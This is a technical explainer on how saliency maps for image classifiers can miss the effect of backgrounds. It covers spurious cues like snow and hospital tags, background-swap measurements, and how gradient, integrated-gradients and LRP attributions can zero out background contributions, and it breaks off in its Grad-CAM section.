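# Saliency maps as explanations of image classifiers: what they miss in the background

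## What a saliency map shows and what counts as background

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "horse", "stop sign" or "pneumonia". A saliency map is an image that shows how much importance a method assigns to each pixel or region of the picture for one of those labels. Researchers and clinicians use saliency maps to judge whether a classifier relied on the thing the label names or on something around it. This matters in practice because classifiers have learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them and pneumonia partly by the hospital that took the X-ray.

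### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which pass those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels on a large set of example images. The last layer produces one number per class, called the class score (or logit). In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) trained a network on 1.2 million images to produce 1,000 class scores for each new picture.

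A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Suppose a picture scores 4 for "horse", 2 for "car" and 1 for "boat". The probability of "horse" is exp(4) / (exp(4) + exp(2) + exp(1)), or 84%. If the score for "car" falls to 0 and the other two scores stay the same, the probability of "horse" rises to 94%. This is why Simonyan and colleagues worked with scores rather than probabilities.

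### What the map looks like

The same paper contains some of the first saliency maps for deep networks. For each pixel, Simonyan and colleagues computed how steeply one class score changes as each of the pixel's three colour values changes, ignored whether the score rose or fell, and kept the largest of the three results. This number is the pixel's attribution. A saliency map shows the attributions as brightness on a grid the size of the photograph. Simonyan and colleagues' maps look like a scatter of bright specks, usually denser around the object. Grad-CAM, a popular later method, works on the coarse grid of one of the network's last layers and stretches the result back to full size, which gives a soft coloured blob laid over the photograph.

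Each map concerns one class score on one image. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a method called LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). For one photograph, Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21, and they used LIME to explain each label separately. The guitar was acoustic, and the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard.

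Methods can also disagree about a single decision. A textbook chapter, *Saliency Maps*, shows three methods applied to a photograph of a dog beside a book. A network had labelled the photograph "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Two of the maps mark the dog and some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM marks only the area of the book. We can't check the maps against a known explanation of the network's output, because that explanation is what the maps are supposed to supply.

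Researchers expected from the start that the bright pixels would fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues said so, and used their maps in a contest for locating objects. They took the brightest 5% of pixels as samples of the object and the dimmest 30% as samples of the background, then used a colour-based segmentation program to draw the outline. Their error rate was 46.4%, which is respectable for a network trained on labels alone. The winner, whose training data included object locations, had an error rate of 29.9%. But the procedure treated dim pixels as background by definition, and people still read saliency maps in a similar way.

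### Object, background, artefact

The object is the set of pixels inside the outline (the mask) of the thing the label names, and the background is every other pixel. In a photograph labelled "stop sign", the object is the red octagon, and the background includes the pole, the road and the sky. Even the rider is background in a photograph labelled "horse". The division is less precise in datasets that have only rectangles instead of outlines, because a rectangle around a horse includes the grass between its legs.

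A background artefact is something outside the object that a classifier can use but that does not belong to the class. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found one in chest X-rays, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Tokens differed between hospitals, and so did the share of X-rays labelled as pneumonia, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients by hospital alone reached an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test images. The AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

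An artefact can be spread across much of an image. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and divided each image into 49 regions. On average, about 36 of those regions were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. Some of this hospital signal presumably lies over the lungs, where outlining the object can't separate the two.

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but is not part of what the label means. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give the example of a hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand, where the task is to estimate the patient's age. The tag has no clinical bearing on age, but it is spurious if it appears mostly on children's X-rays, because it then predicts age. A tag that appears equally often at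 every age is still an artefact, but it is not spurious because it doesn't help predict age. A spurious feature can also lie inside the object, as when a watermark runs across the horse.

Background is often fair evidence. A red disc on a roadside pole is more likely to be a traffic sign than the same disc on a shop front. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao and colleagues sorted images by whether a classifier got them right from the whole picture, from the object and from the background. In one category, the classifier was right from the whole picture and from the background, but wrong from the object.

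Whether a classifier should rely on a cue depends on its task. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so tubes appear in many X-rays with that diagnosis. The association is genuine and may hold in every hospital. Yet as Zech and colleagues point out, a classifier that had learned to detect tubes could miss collapsed lungs in patients who have just arrived at an emergency department and don't have a tube yet. A saliency map might highlight the tube, but recognizing the problem requires medical knowledge. Adebayo and colleagues likewise leave it to domain experts to decide which signals are spurious.

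### Three questions

Someone who points at a bright patch and says that the classifier "used" it may mean several different things.

The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show how sensitive the classifier's score is to a slight change in each pixel.

Some saliency methods aim to show how much each region contributed to a score by dividing the score among the pixels, so that the shares add up to the total. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is one such method. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compares it with a sensitivity map on a network that plays the video game Breakout. LRP marked the ball, while the sensitivity map was brightest next to the ball, where the ball's presence would have changed the network's output most.

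Whether a region carries information about the true label depends on how images and labels are associated in the world, so it can't be determined from the network's weights or from a single image.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, use a small example in which the answers come apart. Dressed up as a picture, it has one object pixel and one background pixel. The object pixel has the value y + ε, where y is the quantity the classifier must recover and ε is the lighting. The background pixel records only the lighting, ε. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, and its score is (y + ε) − ε = y. With y = 1 and ε = 3:

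| | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 4 | 3 |
| Change in score per unit change in the pixel | +1 | −1 |
| Contribution to the score (weight times value) | +4 | −3 |
| Information about y when taken alone | some | none |

The background pixel carries no information about y, yet the score is as sensitive to it as to the object pixel, and its contribution is large. Such a feature is called a suppressor because the model uses it to remove noise from features that are informative about the label. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, suggest that lighting and weather could be suppressors in real photographs. They conclude that high importance does not show that a feature is informative, and they question what it means to say that a model bases its decision on a feature.

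Their doubt also arises in the two-pixel example. Repainting the background pixel alone from 3 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 4. Turning off the light in the scene lowers both pixels by 3 and leaves the score at 1. Whether the classifier depends on the background therefore depends on which change one has in mind.

Repainting the background is usually the relevant change for someone judging a decision. The background effect is the change in a class score when the background changes but the object doesn't. An attribution is a different quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, distinguishes the two and warns that most attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions that researchers rarely state and that rarely hold.

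### The wolf and the horse

Saliency maps owe much of their reputation for exposing bad background cues to two demonstrations.

In the first, from 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two of the ten were mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations, which show the patches of the image that contribute most to the label, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

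The shift is large, but the test was easy. Snow fills much of a photograph, anyone can name it, and nearly half the students had suspected it without help. *Why Should I Trust You?* also did not include a wolf classifier that worked properly for comparison, so the result does not show how often the students would have raised a false alarm.

The second case was an accident. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of texture and edges. They did about equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%, but their LRP maps were very different. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector map highlighted the lower left corner, where a photographer's source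 tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they erased the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it found one. Erasing the tag hardly changed the network's output. These edits show, independently of the map, that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. This matters because Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, have since questioned whether a bright watermark in a map reflects what the classifier learned.

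Researchers call such classifiers "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse famous around 1900 for seeming to count. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him. Samek and Müller write in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that, in the extreme case, an explanation reveals this kind of misbehaviour from a single test image. Researchers have since looked for similar cues in foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports finding them with methods built on LRP.

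### When the map lights up the object

A saliency map that highlights a tag can expose a bad classifier, and a map that highlights the object is sometimes taken as proof of a good one. *PeRFception* (2022), which introduced datasets of objects and scenes stored as radiance fields (3D representations from which a program can render pictures), used a variant of Grad-CAM to "verify" that a classifier had avoided overfitting on backgrounds. *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a synthetic collection of traffic signs, uses the fraction of positive attribution that falls on the sign as a score. The remaining fraction is the background share, and the premise is that it should be small in a good explanation.

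The wolf and horse examples do not support using a dark area on a map as evidence that the background had no effect on the score. In both examples the map was bright on the cue, so they don't show how often a map stays dark over a background that does change the score.

Checking saliency maps by hand can miss a problem, as happened with the deep network in the horse study. Its maps generally highlighted the objects, and Lapuschkin and colleagues found no fault when they went through them for all 20 classes. They then used a program to sort the maps into groups, and only then discovered that the network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding that the software adds at the edge of each image to make it square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

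In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds* (2022), Moayeri and colleagues added noise to the object or to the background and found that models differed widely in which of the two hurt their performance more. Yet the models' Grad-CAM maps overlapped with the objects to a similar degree on average. A map that highlights the object may therefore come from a classifier that ignores the background or from one that depends on it, and finding out which requires changing the background.

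## Measuring how much the background affects a decision

Anyone who can run a classifier and edit a picture can measure the background's effect without a saliency map, by putting many different backgrounds behind the same object and recording how the class scores change. This is best done before looking at a map, so that the measured effect can be used to check the map.

### Swapping the background

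Let x be the photograph and m its object mask, which is 1 at every object pixel and 0 everywhere else. A replacement background b is another image of the same size. The composite takes the object's pixels from x and all other pixels from b:

x_b = m × x + (1 − m) × b

Let s be the score of the class that the classifier chose for the original photograph. Over N replacement backgrounds, the mean background effect is

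E = (1/N) × Σ [s(x_b) − s(x)]

If E is −1, the score is on average 1 lower on the new backgrounds than in the original photograph.

A score can fall without changing the label. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so a background that lowers every score by 1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The lead is therefore also worth recording. It is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score of any other class. If the lead drops below zero, the label flips. The flip rate is the share of backgrounds for which this happens.

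Cutting and pasting can also change the scores. Researchers can measure this effect by pasting the object back onto its own background with the same software.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the earlier picture that scores 4 for "horse", 2 for "car" and 1 for "boat" shows a horse standing in a meadow.

| Background | Horse | Car | Boat | Change in "horse" score | Lead of "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
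| Original photograph | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | | 2.0 |
| Same meadow, horse pasted back | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.8 |
| Another meadow | 3.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| Plain wall | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Beach | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| Street | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.9 | −1.4 | −0.5 |
| Harbour | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 | −1.9 | −0.9 |

Across the five new backgrounds, the mean background effect is −1.0. The lead falls from 2.0 to an average of 0.5, and the label changes on two of the five. Pasting alone lowered the lead by 0.2, so roughly 0.8 of the fall comes from the change of scene. Five backgrounds are too few for a precise figure. The standard error of the mean is about 0.3, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 50 backgrounds with the same spread.

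The average lead is still positive, so it doesn't show the two flips. A tester who had tried only the other meadow would have concluded that the background hardly matters.

### ImageNet-9

Most published studies report accuracy over many images rather than scores for a single image. The founding study, *Noise or Signal*, is based on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 by grouping some of these classes into nine broad ones, such as "dog", "insect" and "vehicle", and making seven altered versions of each picture. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used network, that they trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes.

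| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | unchanged | unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from an image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged | 55.8% |
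| Only-BG-T | rectangle filled with copies of the background | unchanged | 43.6% |
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged | 34.0% |

The background gap is the accuracy on Mixed-Same minus the accuracy on Mixed-Rand, here 14.3 percentage points. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap excludes most of the accuracy lost to pasting. The gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues tested whether finer classes or more training images explained this difference and found that neither had much effect.

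Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, both on new backgrounds and on the original photographs, compared with 11% for guessing. Backgrounds in ImageNet therefore carry a lot of information about the label. This result doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses that information, which is why the background gap is needed too. Some of the 40 to 50% may come from the object, because the size of the blanked-out rectangle is a clue to what was in it. A network trained only on objects against black got 23% of the "background-only" pictures right.

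For about 35% of test images, a network classified the original photograph correctly but made a mistake when the same object was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the network needed the background for these images. The 35% figure is probably too high, because pasting itself causes some of the errors. The same network's accuracy fell from 86% to 74% even when the new background came from the right class.

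Training on objects with random backgrounds can reduce a network's dependence on the background. A network trained this way scored about 71% on both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. But its accuracy on the original photographs was 73%, compared with 86% for the network trained on those photographs.

### Larger networks and noisy backgrounds

*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) compared 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photographs. When the object was painted white, a small network still named the right one of 1,000 classes in 0.89% of the pictures, and the largest did so in 5.88%. Yet the larger networks also lost less accuracy when the object stayed and the background changed. Both can be true because a larger network can pick up more cues of every kind, so losing one of them matters less.

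The increase from 0.89% to 5.88% may be partly due to labelling errors. Sehwag and colleagues noticed that the object outlines were sometimes incomplete, so a picture of several ants could still contain an ant after they had painted over the outlined object. They argue that this affects all networks, so they compare networks with each other instead of relying on the absolute figures. But a better network is presumably also better at recognising the remaining ant, so the incomplete outlines may distort the comparison as well.

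The noise test of Moayeri and colleagues avoids pasting altogether. Their dataset, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of each object. With n as the random noise, the two altered versions of a photograph are:

- noisy object: x + m × n
- noisy background: x + (1 − m) × n

They then compared the accuracy under object noise, a_obj, with the accuracy under background noise, a_bg. Since some networks cope better with noise in general, they divided the difference by the largest difference possible at that average accuracy ā:

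relative foreground sensitivity = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. For example, a hypothetical network with 80% accuracy under background noise and 60% under object noise would score 0.20 / 0.60, or 0.33. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the true class adapts the measure to a single photograph.

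All the networks had at least 90% accuracy on clean pictures. Relative foreground sensitivity was lowest for adversarially trained ResNets, which learn from images altered to fool them. It also tended to be low for networks that had learned by comparing images, or images and captions. The class also mattered, and for ships, noise on the background often did more damage than noise on the ship.

Adding noise to the background leaves the scene partly visible and never replaces it with a misleading one. The RIVAL10 figures therefore measure how much a classifier's performance drops when the background is harder to see. They can't be used to predict how it would classify a horse pictured in a harbour.

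### Current models

On the ImageNet-9 test, strong networks now depend less on the background than those of 2020 did. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, report a background gap of about 4.6 points for vision transformers trained with labels. These networks cut the image into square patches and repeatedly exchange information between them. The gap was 5.3 and 6.0 points for two sizes of DINOv2, a transformer that first learned from images without labels. Aniraj and colleagues also built a classifier that first selects the patches showing the object and then classifies the image from those patches alone. Its gap was 2.4 points, which may remain partly because the selection step still has access to the whole image.

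Some classifiers have larger gaps. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) introduced an image encoder trained on captioned images. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. A simple classifier on top of this encoder reached 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of 11.3 points. This was the smallest gap among the encoders compared, which were all the same size and trained on the same data.

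Random backgrounds are also a fairly mild test. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects into scenes from photographs of other classes, and ranked those classes by how similar they were to the object's own class in the final layers of ten classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower in the least similar scenes than in the most similar ones. The decline was steady in every model, but the curves had a different shape when similarity was based on the meanings of the class names.

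In the same study, putting objects on plain or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed, six representative models still classified 13.3% of pictures correctly on average, compared with 0.1% expected by chance. About a quarter of their wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one.

Some combinations of object and background can lower accuracy far more than others. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) used photographs from COCO, a dataset with detailed outlines, to put eight kinds of object on eight kinds of background. Compared with plain grey, a building behind an aeroplane lowered the average accuracy of 20 classifiers by 51 points, while clouds lowered it by only 4. No background changed the accuracy on dogs by more than about 2 points.

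Li then chose the most difficult set of pairings, with each background used once, and tested it on other classifiers and new photographs. Mean accuracy was 43.7%, against 50.3% for random pairings. The weakest classifiers lost the most accuracy, and those trained on more than the standard ImageNet data lost less than the rest. Rarity alone doesn't explain which pairings are hard. Trucks on the sea were difficult, and only 2% of COCO's truck pictures contain the sea. But aeroplanes on buildings were also difficult, even though 37% of COCO's aeroplane pictures contain a building.

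The background also affects models that combine vision and language, such as CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 different settings. The accuracy of one version of CLIP fell by 23.8 points on average, with drops ranging from close to zero for some classes to over 50 points for others.

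Agarwal and colleagues warn against blaming the background for the whole drop, and attribute only 15.6% of the errors on these pictures to it. Confusion between similar classes, such as chimpanzee and siamang, was more common. However, they used their own saliency method to sort the errors. They checked whether the regions it marked as important overlapped with the object or the background, so the 15.6% figure is only as reliable as those saliency maps.

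Removing the background can improve a model's accuracy. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two chat models to pick an object's name from eight options, once with the full scene and once with everything but the object painted grey. InternVL3.5's accuracy fell from 91% to 76% without the background, but the accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, an older model, rose from 62% to 71%. The other objects in the full scenes may have interfered with LLaVA's answers.

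*ORIC* (2025) kept the picture the same and changed the question instead. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL were almost always right about whether an object was present when the object suited the scene, but their scores fell to about 60% when it did not. The comparison used only 50 pairs of questions, but the drop is much too large to be sampling error. It does not measure the background effect as defined here, because the object changes along with its fit to the scene.

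### What to put behind the object

Every replacement removes the old background and adds something new, and the classifier responds to both.

Black, white or grey fill is easy to produce and contains no misleading scene. But few training photographs show an object against a blank background, so the score may drop simply because the picture is unusual. The choice of fill can also matter a great deal. On one standard dataset, Sehwag and colleagues measured 95% accuracy on the original photographs, 75% with white backgrounds and 46% with textured ones. Bersch and colleagues found little difference between black, white and noise. Because these findings differ, trying more than one fill is worthwhile.

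Blurring the background keeps the picture closer to a normal photograph, but it also keeps the colours and rough layout, so a blurred snowfield is still white. *Noise or Signal* reports higher accuracy with blurred backgrounds than with black ones, as expected if some useful information survives the blurring. Blurring therefore probably understates the background's effect.

Real backgrounds let us test the most practical question, which is what the classifier would do if the object were somewhere else. They need to be chosen carefully, because a street scene may contain a car, which would make "car" a reasonable answer. Li accepted only crops with no labelled object and with a single material, such as grass or sky, covering at least 90% of the pixels.

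Generated backgrounds can match the perspective and lighting of the object, but the generator has learned associations of its own. Xiao and colleagues decided against using one to fill the hole left by a removed object because it might, for example, add an insect to a picture of a flower. A model that edits the whole picture may also redraw the object, in which case the change in score can't be attributed to the background alone.

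Cut-out edges are a problem with any kind of replacement. In ImageNet-9, a program drew the outlines, leaving rough edges and small traces of the old background around the objects. Li tested for this by pasting objects back onto their own backgrounds. This changed accuracy by more than one percentage point in 6 of 20 classifiers, and the main comparison excluded those 6. Softening the edges or trimming the outline by a pixel hardly altered the drop in accuracy on the difficult pairings, so the edges were not the main cause of the drop in that experiment.

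Shadows and reflections are harder to handle, because even a perfect outline doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. The horse's shadow lies on the grass, outside the mask. Replacing the grass removes the shadow and the evidence it gives of the horse's shape, which makes the background effect look larger. Light from the grass also tints the horse's belly green, and a car's windows show the road behind it. These traces of the old background inside the mask stay in every composite, so they make the effect look smaller. Pasting the object back onto its own background doesn't reveal either problem, because the shadow is present again and the tint matches the grass.

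### From the average to one photograph

The background gap measures the net fall in accuracy, so a gap of 5 points can occur even when the background affects more than 5% of the pictures. If random backgrounds turn 8% of the answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, the gap is 5 points, but 11% of the answers have changed. The gap also doesn't count pictures on which the score fell sharply but the label stayed the same.

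The average also mixes very different cases. In Li's experiment, buildings behind aeroplanes badly affected the classifiers, but what was behind a dog made almost no difference. Even the direction of the effect can vary. Bersch and colleagues looked at scenes one by one and found that accuracy was lower for objects less related to the scene in most scenes, but higher in some, more often rooms and other human settings than landscapes. A low average is therefore weak evidence about an unusual photograph, and a high average doesn't prove that the background decided a particular case.

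Measuring the background's effect on a single image requires composites of that image with different backgrounds and a rule for what counts as a large effect. *DECAF* (You, 2026) applied such a rule to 72 models on ImageNet-9. It counted a model as relying on an image's background if the model was right with a background from the same class, but a background from a random class changed the predicted label or lowered the probability of the true class by at least 0.20. The threshold is arbitrary, but it is easy to understand and change.

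You also took images on which the swap had almost no effect and altered their backgrounds in other ways. For some of them, the label changed or the probability of the true class moved by 0.20 or more. So one replacement with little effect is not enough to rule out the background's influence on the decision.

Searching for a harmful replacement overstates how much a decision depends on the background. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of objects, at least one background in their collection made the network name the background's class instead. One picture of an insect's surroundings had this effect on about half of all the other objects. If testers can try any number of backgrounds, nearly every decision will turn out to depend on the background. Testers should therefore fix the set of replacements in advance and choose ones that resemble the settings where the classifier will be used.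 For a chest X-ray classifier, the replacements should come from X-rays taken at other hospitals.

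## How saliency methods compute their scores, and where background contributions are lost

A dark background in a saliency map can mean that the background had little effect on the classifier's score, but it can also result from how the method computes its values. Most methods include a step that can turn a real contribution into zero. This step differs between methods, so readers need to know which method produced a map to interpret its dark areas.

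A toy classifier with two inputs makes these steps easy to follow. Let o measure how clearly a picture shows a horse, and let b measure how much the background looks like a meadow. The score for "horse" is

f = o + o × b

A clear horse (o = 1) adds 1 point to the score, and a meadow (b = 1) adds another point only if there is a horse in it. With both present, the score is 2. Replacing the meadow with a quite different background sets b to 0 and lowers the score to 1, so the background effect is −1, half the original score.

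### One class at a time

A saliency map explains a single class score, but the label depends on that score's lead over the scores of the other classes. Whichever method is used, the map therefore misses any influence the background has through those other scores. In the earlier example, moving the horse from its meadow to the harbour reduced the lead of the "horse" score, and about a third of that reduction came from a rise in a rival class's score, which a map of the "horse" score can't show.

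The remedy is to map the difference between two class scores. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced DeepLIFT and used this difference to find the pixels that made a handwritten digit an 8 rather than a 3 or a 6. The same subtraction works for the "horse" and "boat" scores.

### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear classifier, in which every pixel has a weight and the size of the weight measures the pixel's importance. Deep networks aren't linear, but close to a given picture x a linear formula approximates them:

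s(x′) ≈ s(x) + Σ gᵢ × (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as input i changes, and the map shows its magnitude. In the toy classifier, the gradient is 1 + b = 2 for the object and o = 1 for the background. The background gradient equals the drop in score when the meadow is removed, because the score is linear in b while the horse stays in the image.

The approximation holds only for small changes, and replacing a background is a large one. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function

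f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Many image networks apply ReLU after each layer, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x measures the snow in an image and the score for "wolf" is f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, slightly more or less snow doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0. Because of this effect, called saturation, the map is black over the snow even though the score would be 0 without any snow.

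Guided Backpropagation is a variant that produces cleaner maps. It follows the gradient back from the score to the pixels and sets negative values to zero at every ReLU. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can therefore fail to mark anything that counts against a class, such as a street that lowers the "horse" score.

### Measuring against a baseline

Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the input:

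aᵢ = xᵢ × gᵢ

In the toy classifier, the object (the horse) gets 2 and the background (the meadow) gets 1. These add up to 3, although the classifier's score is only 2, because both numbers include the point that comes from the horse and the meadow together.

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with both the double counting and the saturation. It requires a baseline x′, usually a black image. The method fades the picture in from the baseline and averages the gradient along the way:

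aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ gᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of o = b = 0, both inputs of the toy classifier equal α at stage α of the fade. The gradient is 1 + α for the object, which averages 1.5, and α for the background, which averages 0.5. The attributions of 1.5 and 0.5 add up to 2, the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. In the snow example, integrated gradients assigns the snow its full point.

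Saturation probably matters more for some tasks than for others. Shrikumar and colleagues found that integrated gradients and gradient times input performed about equally well on handwritten digits, which suggests that saturation is uncommon in that task.

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) creates a new gap, because a pixel with the same colour as the baseline scores exactly 0, however the classifier uses it. With a black baseline, a black night sky and the empty area around an X-ray both score 0. Gradient times input has the same gap because it implicitly uses a baseline of zeros. An input of zero isn't always black, though, since Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on zero-centred images, where zero stood for the average training image. For such a network, gradient times input would give a score of 0 to an average-coloured background instead of a black one.

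Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and no recognisable content. They accept a noise image as an alternative to a black one, although black may produce cleaner edges. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against, and sometimes to average over several baselines.

For measuring the background effect, the appropriate baseline is a composite x_b of the kind described in the previous section, with the same object in front of another background. Every object pixel then equals its baseline value and gets an attribution of 0, so by completeness the background attributions add up to s(x) − s(x_b). Averaged over many replacement backgrounds, this sum is the mean background effect E with the sign reversed. The same number can be computed from the scores alone, so the map only adds a suggestion of where in the background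 the effect comes from.

A pixel can also differ from the baseline and still get no credit. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. If x₁ represents the object and x₂ the background, the object is always smaller as both inputs increase proportionally from zero. The object therefore gets a credit of 1 and the background gets 0, even though removing the background would lower the score from 1 to 0. Shapley values, a method explained below, give each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

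Software approximates the integral by summing gradients at 20 to 300 stages of the fade. Sundararajan and colleagues found this accurate to within 5%, and they advise checking that the attributions add up to approximately the change in the model's score over the fade. An error of that size could matter if the background's contribution is small.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, begins with the class score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. Suppose unit j in one layer has relevance Rⱼ, and unit i in the layer below contributed zᵢⱼ to it, which is the value of unit i times the connecting weight. Unit i then receives

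Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

For example, a unit with relevance 2 might receive +3 from the horse, +1 from the grass and −2 from a fence. The basic rule assigns them relevances of 3, 1 and −2, which add up to 2.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) demonstrates that LRP reduces to gradient times input in networks whose activation functions consist of straight pieces, as ReLU does. The basic rule therefore has the same hidden baseline of zero. Its maps also tend to be noisy, so researchers often use modified rules, which *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compares on biological networks:

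- The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions. In the example, the horse gets 1.5, the grass 0.5 and the fence 0. The total is still 2, but the fence has disappeared, even though removing it would raise the sum from 2 to 4.
- The γ rule increases the positive weights without removing the negative ones, so it has a milder form of the same bias.
- The αβ rule multiplies positive and negative contributions by separate factors, and setting β to 0 removes the negative ones.
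- The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator. As *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) explains, this absorbs some of the relevance when contributions are weak or contradictory. If the horse contributes +3 and the background −2.8, the sum is 0.2, and an ε of 0.2 removes half the relevance that would pass through the unit.

Users have to tune or mix these rules to suit the dataset, so "an LRP map" can refer to many different calculations. Even when a map shows only positive relevance, the background may have lowered the classifier's score considerably.

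LRP also depends on how a network arrives at its score. Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks that always produce the same output:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both outputs are 1. If LRP divides the relevance among the inputs and ignores the constants, x₂ gets −0.5 in the first network and −1 in the second. If x₂ is the background, replacing it has the same effect in both networks, but its attribution is twice as large in the second map.

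### Grad-CAM

*Lost in Context* (Adhikari and Mopuri, 2024) shows an image in which Grad-CAM highlights a sofa, although the lakeside setting influenced the network's prediction. One example proves little, but several steps in Grad-CAM could produce such a map.

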